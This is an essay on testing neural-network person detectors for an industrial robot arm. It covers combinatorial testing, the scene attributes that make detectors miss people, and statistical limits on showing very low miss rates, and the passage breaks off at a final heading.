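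A neural network multiplies pixel values by learned weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this over many layers. It has no line of code that checks for kneeling or glare. Some of the functions switch on and off, which is a kind of branch, but each switch depends on a sum of many numbers rather than on one or two conditions a person could name. If small combinations also make detectors fail, it must be for some other reason.

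A learned detector may fail on kneeling workers in glare because its training data contains hardly any. But this gives no reason to expect that failures depend on only a few attributes, since larger combinations are more likely to be missing from the data. A training set of 10,000 images can contain every pair and every triple of values in the robot area and still leave at least four fifths of the 51,840 cells empty. The detector has to generalise to those cells, and we can't predict from the interaction rule how well it will do so.

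Another possibility is that difficulties add up. Suppose the detector's confidence starts at 1.00, it reports a person whenever the confidence is above 0.50, and each of the eight attributes has one hard value that lowers the confidence by 0.11. With four hard values, the confidence is 0.56 and the detector finds the worker, but a fifth lowers it to 0.45 and the detector misses the worker. Every trigger then has five values, so even a four-way array isn't guaranteed to include a test that exposes the failure.

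These failures would be easy to find, though. Five or more hard values occur in 1,715 of the cells (3.3%), so 120 randomly chosen tests would include at least one such cell 98% of the time. A tester who suspected this pattern could also combine all the hard values in one scene. A trigger with many conditions isn't necessarily hard to find, because the chance of hitting a failure at random depends on how many cells fail. A failure that needs one particular triple can occupy far fewer cells than this one.

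### Experiments on networks

Applying the rule to neural networks began as a hypothesis. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) proposed that small combinations of image changes would also trigger most of a network's inconsistent behaviour. They tested networks that predict a steering angle from a road image, using changes such as blurring, brightening and rotating. They kept only the changes that were harmless alone, each moving the predicted angle by no more than 2.5 degrees, and combined these in a pairwise array. For one starting image, 29 of the 121 tests moved one network's prediction by more than a set threshold, and 95 did so for another network.

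So changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. But each test could combine up to seven kinds of change, and the experiment doesn't show how many of them a failure needed. Two might have been enough, or seven small changes might have added up to a large one. To find out, the researchers would have had to remove the changes one at a time from each failing test. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe their results as initial support for the hypothesis, but that seems to overstate the evidence that failures need only a small number of changes.

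Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, report figures for single changes and for combinations. They also tested a steering network, trained on images from a driving simulator. One of the rules was that a car already in the leftmost lane, and not at an intersection, should not steer left. They took 100 images in which the network obeyed the rule, had an AI image editor change one feature ten times in each, and counted how often the network now broke it. (None of these figures is a rate of missed people.)

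| What the editor changed | Rule broken |
|---|---|
| Lighting | 29.1% |
| Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| Both | 51.3% |

The results don't establish Mozumder and colleagues' conclusion that combined changes amplify the network's weaknesses. If the two changes acted independently, the network would satisfy the rule in 0.709 × 0.733 = 52% of the images with both changes and violate it in 48%. The observed violation rate of 51.3% is only three points higher, and this difference could well be chance, since each percentage is based on about 1,000 images.

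Even a larger gap would not have been enough to show that the changes interact. If they don't interact, an image with both changes fails only if one of them alone would have made it fail. The combined failure rate would then be 29.1% if both changes affect the same images, and 55.8%, the sum of the two separate rates, if they affect entirely different images. The observed rate falls within this range, so the figures are compatible with no interaction.

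Another result from the same study is better evidence of an interaction, and it raises a problem for covering arrays. Here the network had to avoid accelerating towards a nearby vehicle. Making the vehicle green caused failures in 39.7% of tests, and making it a truck caused failures in 10.5%. Making it a green truck caused failures in 25.5%. If adding a condition could never reduce failures, this figure would have been at least 39.7%. The editor may have drawn green trucks differently from green cars. But if one value can hide the effect of another, a detector can pass every test in a covering array that includes a harmful combination, because other values in the same row hide the combination's effect.

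Some results also suggested that difficulties accumulate. When the editor changed the whole background, the steering network broke the leftmost-lane rule in about 90% of tests, far more often than after most changes to a single feature. Broad background changes also caused more failures than changes to individual features in a NASA rover's detector for traffic cones and pedestrians.

To show that a failure requires a combination of changes, researchers have to test the same image with each change separately and then with the changes together. Wan and Wang (2026) do this in *M3-Test* for models that answer written questions about images. They apply five kinds of image change, such as blur, and five kinds of text change, such as misspelling, each at four strengths. This gives 40 single changes and 400 pairs of one image change and one text change.

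Two Qwen models failed under at least one combination on 26% and 29% of the questions they had answered correctly under all 40 single changes. In one case, the model gave the right colour, black, when the image was slightly blurred or the question contained a few wrong characters, but answered brown with both changes. Most of the failures were real, since about 90% recurred when Wan and Wang reran them and a manual review confirmed 80% of the 71 it covered.

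However, failures were rare for any given combination, so one test per combination would usually have passed. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, and over 70% of the questions never failed. Most of the others failed under several combinations. Two questions with the same blur and the same kind of misspelling could therefore give different results, which contradicts the premise that cells are uniform.

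These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a detector doesn't have to read misspelled questions, so the percentages don't carry over to the robot hall. A team could still use the method there by filming the same worker in grey overalls, then in glare, then in both, and counting how often the detector fails only when the two are combined.

The most encouraging results for small combinations come from *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026), which measures the share of images that a network still gets right after a set of changes. If the changes act independently, the shares multiply. For example, a network that gets 90%, 80% and 70% right under three changes applied separately should get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% right under all three together. Since changes often don't act independently, the team runs every test with one or two changes and trains a second model on the results to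 predict the share for three or four.

Across five tasks, including finding objects in street scenes, the predictions of average accuracy were off by less than 7%. When all three changes were severe, the largest error was about 11 percentage points. Arif and colleagues warn that the method can fail when three changes have a joint effect that doesn't appear in any pair, and suggest running a few larger tests where people suspect this.

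So average accuracy may be fairly predictable from small combinations even though failures on individual images are not. A few surprising failures hardly change an average over a thousand images. The average may be good enough for ordinary uses of image recognition, but the robot arm is allowed to dangerously miss only one entry in ten million at level d. An error of even one percentage point in the predicted accuracy would be 100,000 times that allowance.

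### Interactions between patches are something else

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, find that many kinds of network learn "low-order" interactions strongly. This sounds like the interaction rule, but the terms have a different meaning. Deng and colleagues divide an image into patches and hide some of them. For two patches i and j, and a set S of other patches that remain visible, they calculate

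Δ = [v(S, i, j) − v(S, j)] − [v(S, i) − v(S)],

where v is the network's output when only the patches in brackets are visible. Suppose i contains a worker's head and j a shoulder, and the output is a confidence score. It might be 0.2 with neither visible, 0.4 with the head, 0.3 with the shoulder and 0.9 with both. Then Δ = (0.9 − 0.3) − (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.4, so the head adds more when the shoulder is also visible.

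The order of an interaction between two patches is the number of patches in S. It is low when little else is visible and high when nearly everything else is. The order therefore measures context, whereas t is the number of scene conditions required for a failure.

A scene attribute usually affects many patches at once. Dimming the lights changes all of them, and kneeling moves the worker's outline across dozens. A tester would count a failure that occurs whenever the light is dim as having one condition, even if it involves interactions between hundreds of patches. Deng and colleagues also find that networks learn both low-order and high-order interactions strongly, and are weak only at those of intermediate order. Their finding therefore wouldn't support testing only small combinations even if patches were equivalent to attributes.

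### Does coverage predict error?

Even if the argument for small combinations is only partly right for networks, gaps in coverage could still be a useful warning sign. A detector might make more mistakes on combinations missing from its training data, as the network trained on upright digits did on rotated ones.

In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) looked for a similar effect in six small datasets, which were tables of numbers or categories describing things like wines, rice grains and cars. They trained three simple classifiers on each dataset and separated the test examples that a classifier got right from those it got wrong. For each group, they measured what share of the combinations in the training data was absent. This share differed between the two groups in almost every case, but the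 size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset.

They then transformed the data so that examples of different classes were further apart. In 10 of 18 comparisons, at least one transformation increased the difference. For rice grains, every transformation reduced it.

Part of the difference may come from group size. At 92% accuracy, there are less than a tenth as many wrong answers as right ones. A smaller group usually contains fewer combinations, so more of the training combinations will be missing from it, whether or not they are related to the errors. Cody and Freeman also find that the difference grows with accuracy, which this effect alone could produce. Comparing groups of equal size would be more convincing.

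Other researchers measure coverage inside the network. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes DeepCT, a tool that records which combinations of neurons the tests have activated and generates new inputs for the missing ones. This can be slow for large networks. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that their pairwise tests activated many more neurons than the original images did, in some cases over ten times as many in one part of a network, but they left for later work the question of whether this was related to finding faults. According to Wan and Wang, subsequent research shows that increasing neuron coverage doesn't always help find defects.

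Wan and Wang also compared coverage with other ways of choosing tests. They gave each method 25 combinations per question and counted how many of the vulnerable questions it found.

| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Vulnerable questions found (two Qwen models) |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Changes that most often broke other models | About 80% |

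The covering array did better than chance, but knowing what had failed before helped much more. The array treated the kind and strength of each change as four separate attributes. A failure that occurs only when light blur is combined with one particular strength of misspelling therefore depends on four values, and a pairwise array can easily miss it. Starting with the strongest changes wasn't sufficient either, because 11% to 14% of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength failed under some milder one.

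For the robot arm, this suggests using a covering array as a baseline and devoting the remaining time to conditions where earlier detectors performed poorly.

### A triple that usually passes

Suppose the detector has only one weakness across the eight attributes in the robot area. It sometimes misses workers who kneel in grey overalls with glare from a loading door behind them. Any two of these conditions without the third cause no misses.

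Pose, clothing and lighting have 120 combinations, so a randomly chosen cell has a 1 in 120 chance of containing this triple. The probability that thirty random tests include it at least once is 1 − (119/120)³⁰, or about 22%. A three-way array always includes it, and an array with the minimum of 120 tests includes it exactly once. If the detector always missed the worker in this situation, that single test would reveal the problem.

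Now suppose it misses the worker in only one in five such scenes. The single test then passes 80% of the time, even though the array has complete three-way coverage and the trigger has only three values. Thirty random tests would reveal the weakness 5% of the time.

This can happen even if the detector always gives the same answer for the same image, because scenes within the cell differ in details that aren't on the list. Covering arrays were designed to find a different kind of fault. As Lanus, Lee and colleagues point out in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, many faults in traditional software are deterministic, so a harmful combination has to appear in the tests only once.

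To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, the testers would need 14 different scenes containing the triple. They don't know which triple is harmful, so they would have to repeat the whole array 14 times with fresh scenes. That is 1,680 scenes, or 280 hours of work.

Raising t has a similar effect, because larger combinations repeat the smaller ones inside them. A four-way array must combine the triple with all four levels of occlusion, so it contains the triple at least four times, and the chance that all four tests pass is 41%. A five-way array contains it at least 16 times, which reduces the chance to 3%, but needs at least 1,920 scenes. (These figures assume that results in different scenes are independent.)

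Suppose one entry in a thousand involves a worker kneeling in grey overalls against the glare, and the detector dangerously misses the worker in one in five of those entries. This weakness alone would cause one dangerous miss in every 5,000 entries. At ten entries an hour, that is 2,000 times the limit for level d.

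## Which attributes make detectors miss people, and how many misses do they explain?

Most measurements of which attributes make detectors miss people come from street images, because researchers on automated driving have labelled many pedestrians. In these images, detectors miss far more people when their legs are hidden, when it is dark, or when the person is a child. Pose has a smaller effect. Nobody seems to have measured how many misses a whole list of attributes explains together, but partial figures suggest that many remain unexplained.

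### Pose and hidden joints

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on EuroCity Persons Dense Pose, a dataset of street images from 31 European cities. The images contain 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall. The labels give the direction each pedestrian faces and the position and visibility of 17 points on the body, such as ankles and eyes. The team used these points to calculate whether the legs were straight and close together and whether an elbow was bent.

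A detector attaches a confidence score to each box it draws, and the user decides how low a score to accept. With a threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians on average, ranging from 5.6% for Cascade R-CNN to 41.9% for MGAN. The threshold matters a great deal. ALFNet missed 34.1% at 0.25 but only 7.2% when the team accepted every box. (Accepting more boxes also means more false alarms, so a robot would keep stopping for nothing.)

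Hidden legs had the largest effect. The miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 points for eyes, ears and the nose. The effects of these 17 body parts overlap, because a parked car, for example, usually hides both knees and both ankles at once. The figure for the head may be too low, because an eye counts as hidden when the person faces away, and the detectors were better at finding people from behind than from any other direction.

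The differences for pose were smaller. Detectors missed people with straight legs close together, who are usually standing still, 6.8 points more often than people with bent or separated legs. They missed people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from the back and 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front. All these differences kept their direction when the team repeated the analysis on pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, and their averages changed by less than 1.5 points.

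Pedestrians with straight arms were harder to detect, and they made up three quarters of the pedestrians. A tester who looked only for unusual poses would miss this weakness.

Part of the effect of hidden legs may come from the scoring. A detection counts only if the predicted and labelled boxes overlap by at least half, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the labelled box includes the hidden part of the body, a tight box around the person's head and shoulders counts as a miss, although a robot would still stop. Training the small YOLOv12 model on more pedestrian images cut the effect of a hidden left ankle from 32.7 points to 20.9, even though the model's overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. Perhaps the model had partly learned to draw its boxes differently.

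### Children, darkness and rain

In an earlier study, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined how detection varied with pedestrian demographics and time of day. They ran eight detectors on four sets of street images, including CityPersons, day and night images from EuroCity Persons, and the American dataset BDD100K. They labelled age for 20,115 people, gender for 16,070 and skin tone for 3,513, and used only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion.

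| Group | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Adults / children | 23.8% / 43.9% |
| Adults by day / at night | 18.8% / 37.7% |
| Adults in dry weather / in rain | 17.9% / 29.1% |
| Men / women by day | 17.2% / 17.3% |
| Men / women at night | 33.2% / 36.6% |
| Light skin / dark skin | 30.2% / 29.7% |

The difference in miss rate between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they occupy fewer pixels, and the people the detectors missed did tend to be small in the image. At night the average miss rate for children reached 63.2%, but this figure is based on only about 70 children. Six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men at night, but there was almost no difference by day.

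Darkness affected some detectors more than others. ALFNet's miss rate for adults rose from 26.5% to 65.1%, while Faster R-CNN's rose only from 4.5% to 7.3%. Rain raised PRNet's miss rate from 33.2% to 53.3% but left Faster R-CNN's nearly unchanged. A team therefore needs to measure the size of these effects on its own detector.

### From differences to shares of misses

A large difference between groups doesn't mean that an attribute explains many misses, because the harder group may be small. If detectors became as good on the harder group as they are on the easier one, the fraction of misses that would disappear is

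share of misses = proportion of people in the harder group × difference in miss rate ÷ overall miss rate

Children made up 2.9% of the people with age labels. Multiplying this share by the 20.1-point difference gives 0.6 points of the overall miss rate of about 24.3%, so the worst difference in the study accounts for roughly 2% of the misses. The other figures come from the same calculation on the published averages.

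| Harder group | Proportion of people | Difference (points) | Share of misses | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle hidden | about 39% | 22.7 | 40% | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |
| Straight arms | 75% | 4.9 | 16% | same |
| Front or side view, compared with back | 70% | 3.3 front, 6.3 side | 14% | same |
| Straight legs close together | 39% | 6.8 | 12% | same |
| Night (adults only) | 26% | 18.9 | 21% | Li and colleagues |
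| Children | 2.9% | 20.1 | 2% | same |

(The proportion for hidden ankles is the average over all 17 points, so that row is approximate.)

These shares are averages over detectors. Leg position accounts for about 10% of MGAN's misses and 25% of the larger YOLOv12 model's. The shares can't be added up, because the same miss can count towards more than one row. For example, a detector might miss somebody only because their arms are straight and their ankles are hidden. Removing either condition would prevent the miss, so it counts towards both rows. Like any overall figure, the shares depend on the exposure profile, so children would account for none of the misses in the robot hall.

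### Letting a program look for weak groups

The studies above each began with a few attributes that the researchers suspected. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, start from a longer list and search it automatically. They use CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, to label each pedestrian with the best-fitting description, such as "dark clothing" or "bright clothing". A second program then groups the pedestrians by every single attribute value and every pair of values, and ranks the groups by error rate and size.

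For a Faster R-CNN detector on BDD100K, the worst of the top five groups contained 14.2% of the pedestrians and had an error rate of 22.1%, compared with about 5.7% overall. This group would therefore contain about 55% of all errors, a large share for one pair of attributes. However, its error rate is an estimate that corrects for CLIP's labelling mistakes, and it may be too high.

The correction is needed because wrong labels make weaknesses look smaller. Suppose a detector misses 30% of kneeling workers and 5% of everyone else. If only 60% of the workers labelled "kneeling" are really kneeling, the miss rate in that group will be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. A team that has checked a sample of the labels by hand can work backwards from 20% to 30%. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 images per attribute. In a trial on celebrity portraits with reliable labels, a network failed to recognise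 69% of the women wearing hats as people. The rate calculated from CLIP's labels was only 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people with a hat and no beard, the corrected rate was too high, at 69% when the true rate was 51%.

Working backwards like this assumes that labelling mistakes are independent of the detector's mistakes, which is doubtful because people in dark, blurred images are harder both to label and to detect. Skin colour, clothing colour and occlusion recurred in the weak groups on BDD100K and Cityscapes, whereas Li and colleagues, using human labels, found almost no average difference by skin tone on BDD100K. The detectors were different, so both results could be right. But CLIP may also have labelled people as dark-skinned because the image was dark. On Cityscapes, only about 55% of its "dark skin" labels were correct.

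A longer list of attributes doesn't help if the important one is still missing. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to propose the attributes. The model describes how pairs of images from the dataset differ and suggests properties that might make the task difficult. Its list covers the object, the background and the whole image, with attributes such as background clutter and sharpness. The model then labels every image, and a search program examines combinations of three attribute values, dropping any group with fewer than ten images.

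This search found between 2,014 and 4,808 weak groups for each of four detectors on cars and pedestrians in the KITTI street dataset. A group counted as weak if the average overlap between predicted and labelled boxes was at least 0.2 below the detector's overall average. The detectors largely had the same weaknesses, and the worst tenth of their groups overlapped by 86% on average.

The thousands of weak groups may reflect far fewer separate weaknesses, because one badly detected pedestrian can belong to many groups and small groups can look weak by chance. If a detector missed exactly 20% of people under all conditions, a group of ten would still have a 12% chance of containing four or more misses, which would put its miss rate at least 20 points above the average. The agreement between the four detectors is some evidence that the weaknesses are real, but all four ran on the same images,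 so a few hard images could lower the same groups' scores each time. Adding training images from the weak groups is a better check. When Chen and colleagues trained a detector on 500 extra images selected this way, its accuracy score rose from 0.651 to 0.683, compared with 0.655 for 500 random images.

Searching existing images reveals little about rare combinations of attributes, because the search needs at least a few examples of each. PromptAttack, a method published by Metzen and colleagues in 2023, generates images of such combinations instead. Gannamaneni and colleagues describe it as another way to find weaknesses linked to the attributes of an operational domain, but warn that generated images may differ from real ones and so bias the results. If a detector misses a generated worker under a tarpaulin, the team should film a real one and test the detector on that footage before drawing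 conclusions.

### Faint outlines and flat patches

Some of the properties that matter most describe the image more than the person. *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022), a master's thesis written in Frankfurt in cooperation with Volkswagen, examined 21 candidate factors. Smajić trained six detectors and tested them on about 145,500 synthetic images and 500 real ones from CityPersons, then plotted performance against each factor, judged the graphs by eye, and kept 16 of the factors.

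Four of the attributes severely affected detection on both datasets. Two are familiar: occlusion and the ratio of the bounding box's width to its height, which changes when somebody sits or bends. The other two are entropy, which measures how varied the pixels around the person are and is low for a flat grey patch, and boundary edge strength, which measures how sharply the image changes along the person's outline. When the outline was faintest, detection performance fell by about 50% on both datasets. Both training sets contained many people with faint outlines, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the drop.

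A list of poses and clothes would not normally include boundary edge strength, which is how clearly a person's outline stands out from the background. It partly results from listed attributes, because grey overalls in front of grey machinery in dim light often produce a faint outline. But a covering array row with these three values doesn't guarantee a faint outline, since a lamp behind the worker could make it sharp. A program can calculate edge strength from any image in which somebody has marked the person's outline, so testers can check after filming whether they have enough faint outlines and add scenes if they don't.

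The five rejected factors were brightness, contrast, contrast between person and background, lens flare and darkened image corners. Smajić warns that their rejection doesn't prove they are harmless. Lens flare reduced performance at three of the four levels visible in the graph, but there were too few images to draw a conclusion. This evidence doesn't justify dropping glare from the robot area's list.

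### Is the attribute the cause?

The detectors in the thesis did worst under a clear sky and about 5% better under a partly clouded one. The sky doesn't block the view of pedestrians, so Smajić suspects that some other factor varies with it. The same problem affects most results from street images, because distance, occlusion and pose vary together. Distant pedestrians look small and are more likely to have something in front of them. People standing still may often be waiting between parked cars, in which case occlusion explains some of the 6.8-point difference for leg position. The check on taller pedestrians controls for size but not for occlusion.

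One remedy is to compare people who are alike in every other recorded respect. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) did this with pedestrians from a driving simulator, all based on a fixed set of 3D figures. It measured how well a network's outline of each pedestrian overlapped the true outline, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pedestrians based on figures 9 and 23 scored worst. It then matched each pedestrian with the most similar one based on a different figure, using distance, visibility, size and position in the image.

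| Comparison with the best figure | Difference in average overlap | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 9 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Figure 23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Figures 9 and 23 looked like the same case until each was matched with other figures in similar places. Figure 9 scored badly because it tended to appear in difficult places. Other figures in similar places did about as badly, so more training images of figure 9 would probably have wasted money. Figure 23 was still harder to recognise than the figures it was matched with, which suggests that its appearance was the problem.

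Matching works only for recorded attributes. In a designed test, the crew can vary attributes independently. For example, they can film the same worker standing and kneeling at the same spot, in the same clothes and light. Anything else unusual about the worker or the spot then affects both recordings.

A small covering array isn't enough to show which attributes make detectors miss people. In a 30-row array for the robot area, each pose appears about five times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for leg position, testers would need about 600 separate scenes for each of the two conditions being compared, which would take 200 hours in total at ten minutes a scene. They should need fewer if they film the same worker in both conditions, because that removes much of the other variation.

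### The misses that are left over

None of these studies reports a miss rate for people who are upright, fully visible and well lit. The closest figure comes from Li and colleagues, where the eight detectors missed an average of 18.8% of adults seen by day with little or no occlusion, ranging from 4.5% to 34.8%. That average is 77% of the miss rate for everyone with an age label, so age and darkness together account for less than a quarter of that overall rate. Some of these adults were no doubt far away, bending down or in front of a confusing background, so testing more attributes would explain more of the misses.

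The attributes are also poor at predicting which individuals a detector will miss. Statisticians measure this with variance. If a detector misses a proportion m of people, the variance of the outcome is m(1 − m), and an attribute explains the part that comes from differences between its groups. With the average figures from Khoshkdahan and colleagues, leg position explains about 0.6% of the variance and a hidden ankle about 7%. In the simulator study, the best single attribute explained at most about a quarter of the variance in overlap, and adding more attributes helped less and less. (That study left out pedestrians whom the network missed completely.)

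Some evidence suggests that groups outside the list matter. Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran Spotlight, a method that needs no attributes and looks for clusters of errors in the network's internal representation of the images. On the celebrity portraits, its top cluster contained 2% of the images but a third of the misses. The cluster overlapped only partly with the worst groups from the attribute list, and it was not clear from the images what they had in common. A method that searches for errors will naturally find a cluster full of them, so this result suggests that unlisted groups matter but does not measure how much.

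A team could directly measure the share of misses that the listed attributes don't explain in the robot hall. It would pick the easiest combination of attributes, such as a worker standing in a high-visibility vest in normal light with nothing in the way, and film many entries with different workers at different spots. If the detector misses 2% of these entries and 10% of entries overall, about a fifth of the misses would remain even if every entry had this easiest combination.

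The team would then have to repeat scenes to find out whether the remaining misses are random or come from something it hasn't listed. Suppose it stages 20 scenes in one cell, each with a different worker and spot, and each worker walks in ten times. The detector misses 20 of the 200 entries, or 10%. If the misses are spread thinly over all 20 scenes, the cause is probably something temporary, such as image noise. If the detector instead misses all ten entries in two scenes and none in the other 18, the cause must be something that persists across repeated entries.

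In terms of variance,

m(1 − m) = variance between scenes + average variance within scenes

Here the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. All of it lies between scenes when two scenes fail every time, but nearly all of it lies within scenes when misses are random. In the random case, chance alone adds about 0.009 to the apparent variance between scenes. The team can add up these figures over many cells, weighting each cell by how often it occurs in the hall, to estimate how much of the variation comes from lasting factors missing from its list. It can also study the recordings of the two failing scenes and return to the hall to test whether changing the worker's jacket or moving the crate stops the misses.

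## What miss rate does a passed test support?

If a detector misses nothing in n trials, the tester can claim a miss rate below about 3/n. A thousand trials without a miss support an upper limit of 0.3%. The robot arm at level d is allowed to dangerously miss only one entry in ten million, so the team would need 30 million trials without a miss. The formula also requires trials that are independent and representative of actual use, and staged tests rarely meet either condition.

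### Three divided by n

Suppose the detector dangerously misses a proportion p of entries. It handles any one entry correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent entries in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester doesn't know p, but can work out how high it would have to be before a clean run became implausible. By convention, that means a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

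(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.) A detector with a higher miss rate would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing, so the tester claims with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower.

Doctors use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

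The bound is an upper limit on the miss rate, not an estimate of it. A perfect detector and one that fails once in 100,000 entries will both very probably pass 1,000 trials, and both would then have the same 0.3% bound, which only more trials can lower.

| Limit to demonstrate | Entries without a dangerous miss | Time at ten entries an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.4 years |
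| 1 in 1 million (level b) | 3 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million (level d) | 30 million | 342 years |

Counting hours instead of entries gives the same answer for level d. To show fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the arm must run for 3 million hours, or 342 years, without one.

These figures assume a perfect score. With one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the level d test would need 47 million entries. Higher confidence also requires more entries. At the 99.999% that Thumm and colleagues use for their robot, the bound for a perfect score rises from 3/n to 11.5/n.

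A team also shouldn't begin such a test with a detector that only just meets the limit, since it would fail 19 times out of 20. To have a 90% chance of passing, the detector needs a miss rate about 1/28 of the limit the team wants to demonstrate.

### The two papers from 1993

Long before learned detectors, two papers argued that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability expected of the most critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If an observer starts with no other information, they calculate the probability that it will run for another t hours as

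t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has a 50% chance of running for as long again as it already has without failing. After a year without a dangerous miss, the robot arm would have less than a 1% chance of running for the next million hours without one.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, make the case with aircraft systems, for which a typical requirement is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a tester would wait on average more than a million years to see a failure with one machine, or 114 years with 10,000 machines.

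They also consider repairing the software during testing and extrapolating from its improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The robot arm is an easier case because level d allows 10,000 times as many failures per hour as the aircraft target. Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the lower limit of the level d band. They also point out that a system can be tested much faster than real time if its inputs arrive rarely and take little time to process. An entry every six minutes fits this description fairly well. If replaying one entry takes five seconds, replaying 30 million would take almost five years on one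 computer or 17 days on 100.

So the team's main obstacle is finding 30 million different entries that represent the hall, not computing time. Replaying 1,000 recordings 30,000 times adds no information, and rendered entries are only as representative as the software that draws them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computers have made very large simulated tests feasible since their first paper. They expect the main doubts to shift to other questions, such as whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

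Another option is to collect real entries in many places at once, such as 342 halls for a year. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. A year without a miss in 342 halls supports the level d claim for similar halls that use the same version of the detector.

In the later article, Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it, and how much testing they can do. They reject some readers' view that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

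### What earlier evidence can add

An assessor usually knows more than the test result. The developers may have built good detectors before, or the same detector may already work well elsewhere. The assessor can use Bayesian statistics to take this into account, by stating a prior, which is how likely each possible failure rate seems before the test, and then updating it with the results.

A passed test can add little to the confidence an assessor already had. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but has time to test it for only 1,000 hours, about six weeks. With one prior that gives 50% after a passed test, the chance was already 46% before the test began. The assessor therefore has to justify nearly all of the final confidence with something other than the test.

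A developer's track record is rarely strong enough. If a company has used the same method on ten projects and all ten met their targets, an assessor with no other information would still give the next project a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure that resemblance. It is equally unclear how alike two production halls must be for a detector's record in one to count as evidence about the other.

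The choice of prior can also greatly change how many clean trials are needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares two assessors who both want to be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands. The first treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely and needs 4,602 clean trials. The second specifies only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the least favourable distribution within each range. This assessor needs between 39,000 and 47,000 clean trials, depending on where the ranges begin and end. The first assessor needs about 90% fewer trials because of its additional assumptions, not additional evidence.

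*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" when an event has not yet occurred. Supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results, and a deliberately high bound can distort later calculations that use it. For instance, if engineers add up the 95% bounds for five parts of a stopping chain, the total will probably be much too high, and they may replace the wrong part.

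Both positions seem right, but for different decisions. Somebody choosing which part to improve next needs a realistic estimate for each part. The cautious calculation is easier to defend for the decision about whether to remove the fence, because the worker who walks up to the arm never agreed to the developer's prior.

When a detector is repaired after a miss, assessors also have to decide whether to start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the miss in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. For the assessor with the uniform prior, one failure then raises the total from 4,602 trials to 9,229. This caution makes sense for a learned detector because retraining it on kneeling workers changes weights that it also uses for everyone else, so it could get worse at detecting people it used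 to find.

The records should also distinguish misses from false alarms. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), cautious assessors try to regain their confidence after a single failure. In one scenario, they need about a thousand times as many failure-free trials when their model separates the two kinds of failure as when it combines them. Ignoring the difference made the assessors overconfident, even though they were trying to be conservative.

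### A test that allows no misses

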